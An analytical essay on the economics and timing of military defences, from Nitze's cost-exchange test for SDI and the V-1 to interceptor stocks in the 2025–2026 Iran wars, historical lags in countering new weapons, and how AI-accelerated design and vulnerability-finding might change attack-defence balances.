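In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against Soviet nuclear missiles. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, his arms control adviser Paul Nitze set conditions for deploying them. As TIME reported, a defence had to be able to survive an attack, or it would tempt the enemy to strike first. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding weapons to overcome them (a cost-exchange ratio below 1).

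Nitze reasoned that if missiles were cheaper than defences, the Soviet Union would simply build more missiles. A week after the speech, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, dictated a memo, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, saying that the Soviets were arguing that they would have to enlarge their missile force if SDI went ahead.

Sceptics told TIME that almost any defence in space would be vulnerable to anti-satellite weapons. They also argued that adding weapons had always been cheaper than defending against them, because an interceptor has to be more accurate than its target warhead. One Soviet source estimated that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 per cent as much as SDI. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that many countermeasures would cost more and achieve less than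 critics supposed, and that the cost ratio was no longer a good reason to oppose the programme. Neither side could prove its case because nobody had a finished design to price.

The test still had political effects. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (2010) that it helped officials who wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons put those cuts ahead of missile defence. Their opponents in the administration were counting on ambitious national defences that could not pass the test, but found it hard to object to such a sensible standard.

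### Counting the damage prevented

The main objection to the cost-exchange ratio is that it leaves out the value of what the interceptors protect. By this reasoning, firing another interceptor is worthwhile if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its price.

Suppose each missile in the example would do $30 million of damage, so an undefended salvo would do $3 billion. With two interceptors for each missile, the defender spends $800 million and suffers $270 million of damage, so the defence saves more than $1.9 billion. Yet its cost-exchange ratio is 4, so it fails Nitze's test. A third interceptor for each missile would not be worth buying, because stopping each extra missile would cost $63 million and prevent only $30 million of damage.

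An interceptor can also cost less than the missile it destroys and still not be worth firing. Using a $2 million interceptor against a $5 million missile wastes $2 million if the missile is going to land in an empty desert. Cicurel estimates that in June 2025 Israel and the United States let 316 of Iran's 574 missiles fall in unpopulated areas.

An officer facing an incoming missile should think mainly about the damage it could do, since the attacker has already paid for it. A government planning a defence for the next twenty years also has to consider how its enemy will respond, which was Nitze's question. Damage alone was a poor guide for SDI because a nuclear warhead can do so much damage that stopping even one would have justified almost any price.

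### What the V-1 cost each side

A British wartime study compared what the V-1 flying bomb cost Germany with what it cost the Allies. The study set German spending at 1 and assumed that the Germans had launched 8,000 bombs, according to Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*.

| Cost to the Allies | Compared with German spending of 1 |
|---|---|
| Damage and lost production | 1.46 |
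| Bombing raids against the V-1 | 1.88 |
| Fighter interception | 0.30 |
| Static defences | 0.16 |
| Total | 3.80 |

According to the book, the total falls to about 3 after allowing for the defence of cities on the continent and for other German costs, and the V-1 more than paid for itself in economic terms.

That total includes the damage as well as the cost of the defence. The bombing raids account for four-fifths of the defence spending. The fighters and static defences together cost only 0.46 of what the Germans spent building and launching the bombs, and they destroyed about half of the 8,000. Destroying a bomb therefore cost the British about nine-tenths of what the Germans had spent on it. This figure is an average, and Nitze's test concerns the cost of stopping one more bomb, but the figure suggests that these defences were close to passing.

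The defences look better when measured by the damage they prevented. The half of the bombs that got through did damage worth 1.46, so the half that were stopped might have done about as much again, roughly three times the cost of the fighters and static defences. This estimate is probably a little high, because some of the bombs shot down still exploded on land. The bombing raids are harder to justify, since the Germans replaced the launching sites they lost, but the Allies could afford some waste more easily than Germany could.

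### Iran's missiles in June 2025

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 shows how uncertain a cost-exchange ratio can be. The most expensive interceptor used was the American THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which reaches higher and farther than Patriot. Cicurel puts its price at $12.7 million. With one interceptor for each missile, the ratio would be 51 against an Iranian Emad, which may have cost $250,000, and 2.5 against a $5 million Ghadr. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed that an earlier Iranian attack had cost $11.5 million a missile, which would make the ratio 1.1.

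Cicurel estimates that the missiles fired at Israel cost $1.1–6.6 billion in total and the interceptors about $1.5 billion. The interceptor estimate is almost certainly too low. It assumes that defenders fired 193 THAAD and Israeli Arrow interceptors at missiles heading for Israel, fewer than the 201 missiles Cicurel estimates they destroyed. The figure of 193 comes largely from Arms Control Wonk, which counted interceptors in videos by a photographer in Jordan and warned that its count was a minimum. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* later estimated that the United States used more than 150 THAADs and about 80 ship-launched SM-3 interceptors. At Cicurel's price, the THAADs alone would have cost $1.9 billion.

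Israel's defence ministry said that interceptions had prevented $15 billion of damage, or about $75 million for each of the 201 missiles intercepted. The ministry had an interest in a high figure. The one missile that hit Al Udeid damaged a communications dome worth $15 million. If each intercepted missile would have done that much damage, the total would have been about $3 billion, not far above the likely cost of the interceptors. This estimate leaves out the people the missiles would have killed, so the defence was probably worth its price even on the lower figure.

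The United States could also bear the expense more easily than Iran. By Cicurel's figures, the interceptors cost the United States about 0.004 per cent of its annual economic output, while the missiles cost Iran between 0.25 and 1.5 per cent of its own.

### Stocks and production in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting lasted 39 days before a ceasefire. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* quotes the American commander in the region as saying that the coalition had intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 attack drones. JINSA's March report put the interception rate at over 90 per cent.

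Patriot batteries defending the Gulf states in the Iran war fired interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. Globes' *Are there sufficient interceptors for the Iran war?* reports that they fired 943 in the first four days. At that rate, the American stock of about 2,300 would have lasted about ten days. If factories had already been making 2,000 a year instead of 600, the stock would have lasted about four hours longer.

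In a war of a few weeks, a country therefore depends on the interceptors it has already built, however much it can pay for more. The table combines estimates from CSIS, an American think tank, with prices and production rates from Cicurel, TWZ and other sources.

| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one interceptor | about $4 million | $12.7–15 million |
| US stock before the war | about 2,300 | 452 |
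| US stock at the ceasefire, 8 April | 1,030 | 232–262 |
| US stock on 27 July | 759–827 | 234–278 |
| Yearly output | 600–650 | 96 |
| Planned yearly output | 2,000 by 2030 | 400 |

The sizes of the US stocks of THAAD and Patriot interceptors are secret, and estimates of how much has been used differ. In August, CNN's sources said that the United States had used nearly 80 per cent of its THAADs and about half of its Patriots (Svan 2026), which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called untrue. CSIS's figures imply that it had used less than half of its THAADs but about two-thirds of its Patriots. Three people who had seen Pentagon data told Winkie and Cohen of CNN that CSIS's numbers were close to the government's own.

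About half of all new Patriots go to other countries. At the current rate, the United States would need about five years to replace the roughly 1,500 used. In July the Pentagon agreed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to triple production, but Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, expects the Patriots requested in the 2027 budget to start arriving in May 2029, and concludes that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". According to Watkins (2026), in *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal*, the Pentagon still faced critical shortages in September 2026 unless it acted quickly.

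When interceptors are scarce, defenders have to weigh the damage each one would prevent now against the damage it could prevent later. JINSA noted reports that Israel was letting some missiles through to save interceptors. The share of Iranian missiles hitting populated areas of Israel rose from 3 per cent in the first two weeks to about 27 per cent between 13 and 22 March. Scarcity was probably only part of the reason, because Iran was also firing more cluster warheads, which can scatter dozens of small bombs over several miles even after being intercepted.

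A shortage can also affect countries far from the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* reports that American forces fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel, while Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrow interceptors. Japan and South Korea worried that the United States would have too few interceptors left to help them against China or North Korea.

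The defenders avoided running out of interceptors partly because they attacked Iran's launchers. The number of launchers fell from about 300 on 3 March to 160 on 11 March, and CSIS found that ballistic missile launches had fallen by 90 per cent after a week. Iran still had about 70 per cent of its missiles, according to American intelligence. If it had been able to keep firing at its early rate, the defenders might well have run out of interceptors before Iran ran out of missiles.

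Iran also attacked the defences themselves, as Nitze had feared the Soviets would. It struck a large early-warning radar in Qatar and the radar of a THAAD battery in Jordan. The Gulf states then had to use some of their interceptors to protect the remaining radars.

Cheaper interceptors for ballistic missiles are still in development. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* describes a Pentagon programme that aims to produce them for less than $750,000 each. If they can hit a Ghadr, which costs $5 million, firing two at it would cost less than a third as much as the missile.

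### Shahed drones and interceptor drones

Defenders have found a cheaper way to counter the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia has used against Ukraine since the autumn of 2022. It flies slowly and carries a small warhead, but it can reach targets hundreds of miles away. JINSA puts its price at $50,000–70,000. That seems about right, because two CSIS studies price LUCAS, an American copy, at $35,000 and $55,000.

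The table shows the cost-exchange ratio if a defender destroys a $50,000 drone with one shot. AMRAAM and Sidewinder are missiles that fighter aircraft carry.

| Interceptor | Approximate price | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 80 |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | 21 |
| Sidewinder | $447,000 | 9 |
| Merops interceptor drone | under $10,000 | under 0.2 |

Merops is a small American-made interceptor drone that units in Ukraine have tested in battle. At these prices, a defender could use five of them on each Shahed without spending more than the attacker, and so would roughly break even with a hit rate of only 20 per cent. The comparison leaves out the radars and crews that the interceptors need, but those would have to be very expensive to make a Patriot better value.

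Ukraine could shoot down Shaheds with guns and missiles from the start, but it began using interceptor drones against them in large numbers only in 2025. The lag was roughly two and a half to three years, and Ukraine spent much of it finding a defence it could afford to use every night.

The United States took longer, although it had worked on drone defences for about a decade and had sent prototypes to Ukraine. When Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first four days of the 2026 war, American forces had too few cheap interceptors and often relied on helicopters, fighters and million-dollar missiles. CSIS thinks firing such a missile is better than letting a drone through but is no long-term solution. In April 2026, about three and a half years after the first Shahed attacks on Ukraine, the Army's secretary told Congress that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones.

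The prices may not stay so favourable to the defender. JINSA reports that Iran has fitted some Shaheds with jet engines. These drones fly faster than earlier models, so defenders may need faster and more expensive interceptors.

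## Why some defences came in weeks and others took decades

The longest lags came mostly from weapons that were physically hard to stop or from counters that took a lot of building. Slow decisions added months or years, even when the defender already knew what would work. Cost explains few of the lags, though Ukraine did spend much of its struggle with Shahed drones looking for a defence it could afford.

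The table counts from first effective use. "Never" means that the attacks ended first.

| Weapon, defender and first effective use | First answer | General issue | Tolerable losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege cannon, Italian towns, 1494 | 6 years | Over a century | Disputed |
| Chlorine, British army, April 1915 | 2 days | 11 weeks | Disputed |
| Chlorine, Russian army, May 1915 | Within a week | Over 10 months | Disputed |
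| U-boats, Britain, February 1917 | About a week, for coal ships | 9 months | 13 months |
| Mustard gas, British army, July 1917 | At once, for lungs and eyes | Never, for skin | Never |
| Daylight bombers, Britain, 1940 | Already in service | Already in service | Weeks (disputed) |
| Night bombers, Britain, September 1940 | About 6 months | About 7 months | Disputed |
| U-boat packs, Allies, late 1940 | About a year | Over 2 years | 2½ years |
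| U-boats, American coast, January 1942 | 4 months | Over 4 months | Disputed |
| Window, Germany, July 1943 | Under 4 weeks | 4–7 months | About 4 months |
| V-1, Britain, June 1944 | At once | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| V-2, Britain, September 1944 | Disputed | Never | Never |
| Anti-ship missiles, navies, October 1967 | 6 years | 13 years or more for warships, not yet for merchant ships | Disputed |

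In seven of the thirteen rows, the defender had a partial answer within four weeks, but only the daylight air defence reached general issue that quickly. Most of the delay therefore came after the defender had found a partial answer.

### Counting from the first warning

The order changes if the clock starts when the defender first had warning. This table uses five cases with fairly clear dates.

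| Defence | From first effective use | From first warning |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and fighters against daylight bombers | Already in service | 6½ years |
| Coastal guns against the V-1 | 5 weeks | Over 7 months |
| Helmets against chlorine | 11 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Noisemakers against acoustic torpedoes | 3 months | Most of a year |
| Radar-guided fighters against night bombers | 7 months | About 5 years |

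The daylight defence falls from first place to last, and the gas helmet rises from third to first. But this measure makes defenders with poor intelligence look quick, because the count starts late for them. The British had only days of clear warning about chlorine, so they had little time to waste. They might have built the radar chain faster if they had started later, but they could hardly have built it in seven months.

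### Britain and Russia under gas

Russia had more warning of chlorine than Britain did. The first cloud reached the Russians at Bolimów 39 days after the attack at Ypres, which the Allies had publicised. The two attacks used a similar number of cylinders per kilometre of front, about 950 at Ypres and 1,000 at Bolimów. Russian soldiers had protective pads within a week of their first attack, while British soldiers waited 11 days for theirs.

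Russia fell behind when it needed something better than pads. The Union of Zemstvos, an association of local councils that made supplies for the army, was producing 20,000 wet gauze masks a day. According to *Russian local government during the war and the Union of Zemstvos*, it became clear in August 1915 that the Germans had many gases, and the wet masks were of little use against any except chlorine. The Union decided to make a dry charcoal mask instead. Officials in Petrograd objected to the expense and to replacing masks already in use, so the Union campaigned against them in the press and through learned societies. The officials approved the new mask only in April 1916.

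The Union had reason to defend its own record, and experiments must have taken up some of those eight months. Production then took time because preparing the charcoal required skilled technicians. More than 2,000 people assembled about 25,000 masks a day, so equipping each million soldiers took 40 days. The Union had sent some 8.5 million masks to the front by 20 May 1917. According to the same history, soldiers often did not know how to put the new mask on quickly, but for a long time senior commanders saw no urgent need for the Union's instructors.

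*Who Suffered Most from Gas Warfare* (Roads to the Great War, 2018) exaggerates in claiming that the Russians never mastered systematic defence against gas.

Russia most likely took longer because decisions were slow and production was limited. These causes are hard to separate, since officials were objecting partly to the cost of production. Lack of warning and ignorance of chemistry cannot explain the delay. The two armies also faced different attacks after the first month. On 12 June the Germans emptied more than 4,500 cylinders along three kilometres of the Russian front, or about 1,500 per kilometre, while the British faced no gas clouds between late May and December. According to Cook, the Russians encountered phosgene first and warned the British about it, so the two defences were not independent.

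### Rockets and night bombers

The V-1 and V-2 are the best evidence that physical difficulty matters. Hill commanded the defence against both, but the British countered only the V-1. Warning and resistance inside the organisation were too similar in the two cases to explain the different outcomes.

The effect of physical difficulty is harder to separate from the effect of existing equipment. The V-1 was a small aircraft, so gunners could use radars and predictors that engineers had developed against bombers. They had nothing similar for rockets. More research time might have helped, but probably not much, because American engineers had decades after 1945 and Patriot still did poorly in 1991.

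The same two air forces fought the day and night bombing campaigns, only weeks apart. Interception was physically harder at night, but the British had also given priority to long-range radar and were short of night-fighter pilots. With different priorities, they might have been ready for night bombers sooner and for daylight bombers later.

### Convoys in 1917 and 1942

Convoys required no new technology in either world war, so comparing the two shows how much it helped to know already that convoys worked. Regular ocean convoys began five months into the U-boat campaign of 1917, and regular American coastal convoys began four months into the campaign of 1942. The US Navy's earlier experience with convoys apparently saved it very little time.

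Many officers resisted convoys in both 1917 and 1942. In 1917 a misleading count of sailings made the shortage of escorts look far worse than it was, so this resistance explains much of the British delay. American neutrality also contributed until April. Admiral King's shortage in 1942 was more serious, and it is impossible to tell from the American case how much of the delay came from a lack of ships and how much from his staff's objections to weakly escorted convoys.

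### Building, captured weapons and feedback

The time needed to fortify a town depended on the scale of building. Earth ramparts and brick-faced bastions both protected towns against the same guns, but Arles put up earthworks in thirteen days, while Verona worked on its walls for about forty years. Earthworks were less durable, but a town that could accept a temporary defence was safe from cannon far sooner.

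A captured weapon helped most when the counter was a small change to existing equipment. The RAF went six months or more without a good counter to the German SN-2 radar, then had one about two weeks after capturing a set. Little else had changed in those two weeks, so the captured radar was the main reason.

The Germans gained less from the 10-centimetre radar they recovered near Rotterdam, because their engineers then had to develop and build a new warning receiver. The Israeli navy defeated the Styx without having one to examine.

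The effect of fast feedback is harder to isolate. The gunners on the English coast could see at once whether they had hit a V-1, but they were also receiving new fuzes and radars as they improved. Feedback also helps only if the people responsible for fixing the problem believe it. *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (Cancian, 2018) describes American torpedoes in the Second World War that ran too deep and failed to explode. Senior officers blamed the submarine crews' shooting, and the designers denied that anything was wrong. The navy took years to correct the faults, although every failed attack was evidence of them.

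A defender who counters a weapon quickly can still look slow if the attacker then changes it. Between phosgene and mustard gas, Germany also introduced diphosgene, a related gas, in May 1916, according to 1914-1918-online. If all the gases count as one weapon, Britain had still not countered it by the Armistice, even though the army had dealt with chlorine quickly.

### Finkel's case for flexibility

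Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel, argues in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies put too much effort into predicting the next battlefield. Some surprises will happen anyway, so an army should prepare to recover from them quickly. He argues that this requires flexibility in doctrine, organisation, equipment, and how commanders think and give orders, as well as a way to spread what units have learned.

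Finkel, following the scholar Efraim Kam, argues that a weapon armies already know about can still surprise them if they misjudge its effect. His example is Egypt's use of the Sagger anti-tank missile against Israel in 1973. Defenders also already knew about most of the weapons in the first table. The Admiralty was familiar with submarines in 1917, and Germany understood the principle of Window. This supports Finkel's argument, because better intelligence about which weapons existed would not have helped much.

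Finkel tests his argument on seven cases, which Raphael Marcus, a researcher at King's College London, summarised in a 2014 review.

| Defender | Surprise | Finkel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Second World War | Soviet T-34 tank | Recovered |
| Germany, Second World War | Window | Recovered |
| Israeli army, 1973 | Egyptian anti-tank missiles | Recovered |
| Israeli air force, 1973 | Egyptian anti-aircraft missiles | Recovered |
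| Britain, Second World War | German tanks | Failed |
| France, 1940 | Blitzkrieg, the rapid German tank offensive | Failed |
| Soviet Union, Afghanistan | Guerrilla warfare | Failed |

He grades each recovery. The best result is to recover completely and respond with a new challenge to the enemy. The next best is to neutralise the damage, and the third is to reduce it. A defender who cannot reduce it has failed. By this scale, the British neutralised the V-1 and reduced the harm from mustard gas, but largely failed against the V-2.

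Finkel was right to include failures as well as recoveries. But he used the same cases to work out which kinds of flexibility matter, so they are not an independent test of his answer. An army that recovers is likely to look flexible in hindsight. Marcus found the argument convincing but wanted more than Finkel's one case from a guerrilla war.

The defenders also had very different amounts of time. Germany met the T-34 in 1941, and one of its answers, the Panther tank, did not enter service until 1943. France was out of the war about six weeks after the German offensive began. But time can't be the whole explanation. The 1973 war lasted less than three weeks, and Asher writes that by its end the Israeli air force had a new method of attack and, with help from industry, had figured out how the SAM-6 missile's guidance worked. Cancian points out that France had more and better tanks than Germany,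 and blames its collapse partly on an army that believed it had already lost.

### Why intelligence still helps

Asher, a retired intelligence officer, accepts much of this but thinks Finkel undervalues knowledge of the enemy. In his view, such knowledge prevents surprise far more often than it leads an army into disaster.

The gas attacks of 1915 support him. The Allies did not act on their warnings about chlorine, but the British acted on those about phosgene and held their line easily. The warning was not the only reason, because by then they also had trained gas officers and months of practice. But they needed the warning, not just flexibility, to give every soldier a phosgene helmet before the attack.

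The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a report for the US Army, puts more weight on adapting than on accurate forecasts. It also supports watching for new technology, which it compares to a smoke alarm because both give people time to react.

According to the report, Germany had tested a weapon similar to Window, then stopped the work for fear that the British would learn of it. Michael Handel, a professor of naval strategy, called this an "ostrich-like irrational policy" that lost Germany the defensive battle over its own territory. He exaggerates the damage, since the German night defences soon recovered. Still, Germany could have prepared for this surprise, which is one of Finkel's best examples of recovery.

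### What the comparison leaves out

Historians write mostly about weapons that had dramatic effects. If an army defeats a new shell within a week by changing a drill, the episode may get only a line in a regimental diary. A weapon that the defender counters before its first use leaves even less trace. Knickebein could easily have gone unrecorded in this way, because the British had jammers ready before the night offensive began. Most of the missing cases probably had short lags, so the table makes defenders look slower than they usually were. The table also leaves out weapons that nobody has countered, such as the nuclear-armed missile, which makes defenders look faster.

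The cases are also closely related. Ten of the thirteen in the first table are German attacks, and Britain was the main defender in eight. The same British scientists and factories worked on several of these defences, so progress on one could delay another. Eight possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, so thirteen related cases are too few to show which causes mattered most.

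Another problem is that many windows ended only because the attacks did. Counting the six and a half months of V-2 attacks as the time Britain took to counter them would make the rocket look slightly easier to stop than the night bomber, but leaving the V-2 out would remove one of the longest lags. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study before they recover. They count each patient as unrecovered for as long as they observed them and assume nothing about what happened afterwards.

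The same method works for the seven windows with usable dates. Four closed:

- the V-1, after about 2½ months
- Window, after 4 months
- the U-boats of 1917, after 13 months
- the U-boat packs, after 30 months

The V-2, night bombing and mustard gas windows were arguably still open when the attacks stopped, after 6½, 8 and 16 months. If they are counted as closed at those points, three of the seven windows, or 43 per cent, lasted more than a year. The medical method gives 71 per cent. Two of the seven closed within four months, leaving five-sevenths open. The V-2 and night bombing then drop out of the calculation without having closed, and no other window closed before the end of the first year, so the estimate stays at five-sevenths. Seven windows are far too few to make that figure reliable, but the gap between the two results shows how large an error can come from counting open windows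 as closed.

A better dataset would start from a list of weapons drawn up before anyone knew how they would perform, such as an army's procurement plans or a rival's intelligence warnings, so that it included weapons that failed or were never used. For each weapon and each group of people exposed to it, researchers would record the date of every stage, from the first warning to the point when losses became tolerable again. They would also need the number of attacks as well as hits, the date of each change the attacker made, and the reason the window ended.

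Finkel cites a study by Ronald Sherwin and Barton Whaley of 93 strategic attacks between 1914 and 1973. It found that attackers who used deception were very likely to achieve surprise, though many achieved it without deception. With a similar study of as many weapons, historians could compare defenders who had similar warning and similar factories but differed in whether they had captured an example of the weapon.

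## Would AI-speed weapons development shorten or lengthen the lag?

AI would probably help defenders counter each new weapon sooner, but they could still be exposed more of the time because new weapons would also arrive more often. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI speeds up production and training as much as design. Software offers an early test, because AI models already find flaws in programs much faster than people fix them.

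### A simple model

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the historical cases. Suppose a defender needs 24 months to design a counter and 12 months to deploy it, so the vulnerability window lasts 36 months. If the attacker introduces a new weapon every 120 months (108 for design and 12 for production), the defender is exposed 30 per cent of the time.

If AI made design ten times faster for both sides but did not speed up deployment, the window would fall to 14.4 months. But the attacker's design time would also fall, from 108 months to 10.8, so a new weapon would arrive every 22.8 months and the defender would be exposed 63 per cent of the time. Over ten years, the defender would face about five new weapons instead of one and be exposed for about 76 months instead of 36.

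The attacker gains more because design takes up 90 per cent of its cycle and only two-thirds of the defender's. If *d* and *p* are the defender's design and deployment times, *D* and *P* are the attacker's, and AI makes design *k* times faster, the defender is exposed for this share of the time:

(*d*/*k* + *p*) / (*D*/*k* + *P*)

Faster design raises the share of time the defender is exposed whenever *p*/*P* is larger than *d*/*D*. In the example, *p*/*P* is 1 and *d*/*D* is 0.22, so the share rises. As *k* grows, the design times shrink towards zero and the share approaches *p*/*P*. A defender that deploys no faster than the attacker therefore ends up exposed almost all the time.

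| What AI speeds up | Window (months) | New weapon every (months) | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 120 | 30% |
| Both sides' design, ten times | 14.4 | 22.8 | 63% |
| Both sides' design, ten times, and deployment, twice | 8.4 | 16.8 | 50% |
| Everything, ten times | 3.6 | 12 | 30% |
| Only the defender's design, ten times | 14.4 | 120 | 12% |
| Only the attacker's design, ten times | 36 | 22.8 | 100% |

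In the last row, each weapon arrives before the defender has countered the previous one.

The model probably exaggerates how often new weapons would arrive. A government might not want or be able to afford a new weapon every 24 months. If it introduced one every 48 months, a window of 14.4 months would again leave the defender exposed 30 per cent of the time. The model also assumes that each counter works against only one weapon, but some counters work against several. The charcoal filter in a gas mask, for example, stopped gases its designers had never tested.

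### What a head start changes

A defender that starts work before the weapon's first use shortens the window by the length of that head start. In the example, a six-month head start cuts exposure from 30 to 25 per cent without AI, and from 63 to 37 per cent with it. A twelve-month head start cuts exposure to 20 per cent without AI and 11 per cent with it. The same head start reduces exposure more when AI speeds up design, because it covers a larger share of the shorter window.

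The defender's head start could also shrink, however. Suppose a defender used to learn of a weapon 24 months before its first use, when the attacker still had 12 months of design and 12 months of production left. If design became ten times faster, discovery at the same stage would give 13.2 months of warning. That is 1.2 months less than the 14.4 months the counter takes, and the shortfall is this small only because production still takes the attacker 12 months.

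In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes a similar head start against terrorists and criminals. When a leading AI company first trains a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, few others can afford to build one. The cost of reproducing that ability then falls quickly. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the wide spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer".

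Defenders could use the buffer to train the operators of power and water systems, build new security tools or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Toner thinks companies can lengthen it by delaying the open release of the most capable models, and researchers can do so by getting better at forecasting which dangerous abilities are coming. She opposes trying to permanently stop these abilities from spreading, because governments would have to watch more and more people as the necessary computing power became cheaper.

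A two-year buffer would cover the 14.4-month window in the example but not the 36-month one, so defenders would need to use AI themselves. They would also have to start at once, which defenders who had warning have often failed to do. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking.

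### More effort on both sides

AI could also let both sides do far more of what they already do. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when an attacker and a defender increase their efforts together. In its models of two kinds of conflict, this increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One model describes an invasion across a long border. The attacker can mass its troops at a few points, while the defender has to spread out because it doesn't know where the attack will come. When both armies are small, adding troops to both sides mostly helps the attacker push through the gaps. Once the armies are large enough, the defender can hold every point strongly, and its troops, fighting from cover, have an advantage over an equal number of attackers.

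The other model is of software flaws. A flaw that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix it do not is called a zero-day. Suppose a program has *N* flaws and each side finds *x* of them at random. On average, the attacker then has this many zero-days:

*x*(*N* − *x*) / *N*

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Zero-days the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
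| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If both sides use similar AI tools, they may often find the same flaws, which would leave the attacker with fewer zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was uncertain. In the long run they expected it to favour defence, provided the tools could find most flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought drone swarms might follow the same pattern but doubted that missile defence would. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they add that the effects of greater numbers are easier to predict than those of an entirely new weapon, because both sides develop tactics for a new weapon partly by trial and error, as they did with the tanks of 1916. AI may bring both greater numbers and entirely new weapons, but this argument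 covers only greater numbers.

### Whether the balance ever changes for long

Some people doubt that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence, because earlier technologies rarely seem to have done so for long. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but had no clear long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. This may be because most attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that makes attack easier may not give either side a lasting advantage.

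Deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Defenders had the advantage for most of the First World War, and the death toll was still enormous. The number of deaths also depends on how much people will sacrifice before they give up. The internet is also weak evidence, since businesses put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. Modern encryption probably moved the balance a long way towards defence, and much of today's online trade could not exist without it.

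A temporary change can also do great harm. In 1917 Britain feared starvation long before U-boats lost their advantage. And people can look back only on the changes their societies survived. Most of the advantages in this history were temporary, as the optimists say, but that is less reassuring if new weapons arrive so often that one advantage follows another with hardly a break.

### Nuclear deterrence

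A large enough lead in AI might threaten nuclear deterrence, which has held for decades without an effective defence against a large missile attack. The leading country could perhaps design sensors that find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, break into the rival's command systems, and build better interceptors for any missiles that survived. Like the defender in the last row of the first table, the rival would have no time to respond to one development before the next.

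The country would still have to build and install the sensors and interceptors in large numbers, and its rival might notice. The defence would also have to work almost perfectly, though no leader could test the whole system beforehand. Suppose 200 warheads survive a first strike and the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average two would get through, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be only 13 per cent.

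The rival could also respond fairly quickly by adding decoys and warheads, or by preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, though that would make an accidental war more likely. In the Cold War, Soviet countermeasures set back American submarine tracking for years. A rival might even act before the lead was complete. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

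These answers are fairly convincing against a lead of a year or two in design alone. They would be much weaker if AI also sped up factories, because a rival might then see the new defences only when they were nearly complete. A government could also overestimate its lead and attack when it should not.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI models found under 20 per cent of the software flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic, an AI company, uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source programs, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It reports the flaws to the maintainers and publishes a running count.

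The table compares the November count from Anthropic (2026) with the May figures quoted by Openwall (2026). The last two rows are derived from the others.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. Its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

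The security firm VulnCheck gives a bleaker count. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed in November, 15 more than in early September. Another 4,866 were listed as reported but not fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. The higher figure is the better measure of patches, but by either count most of the reported flaws are still open.

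Many of the open reports may not matter much. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Anthropic usually tells the maintainers first, so this is weak evidence about flaws that attackers find for themselves.

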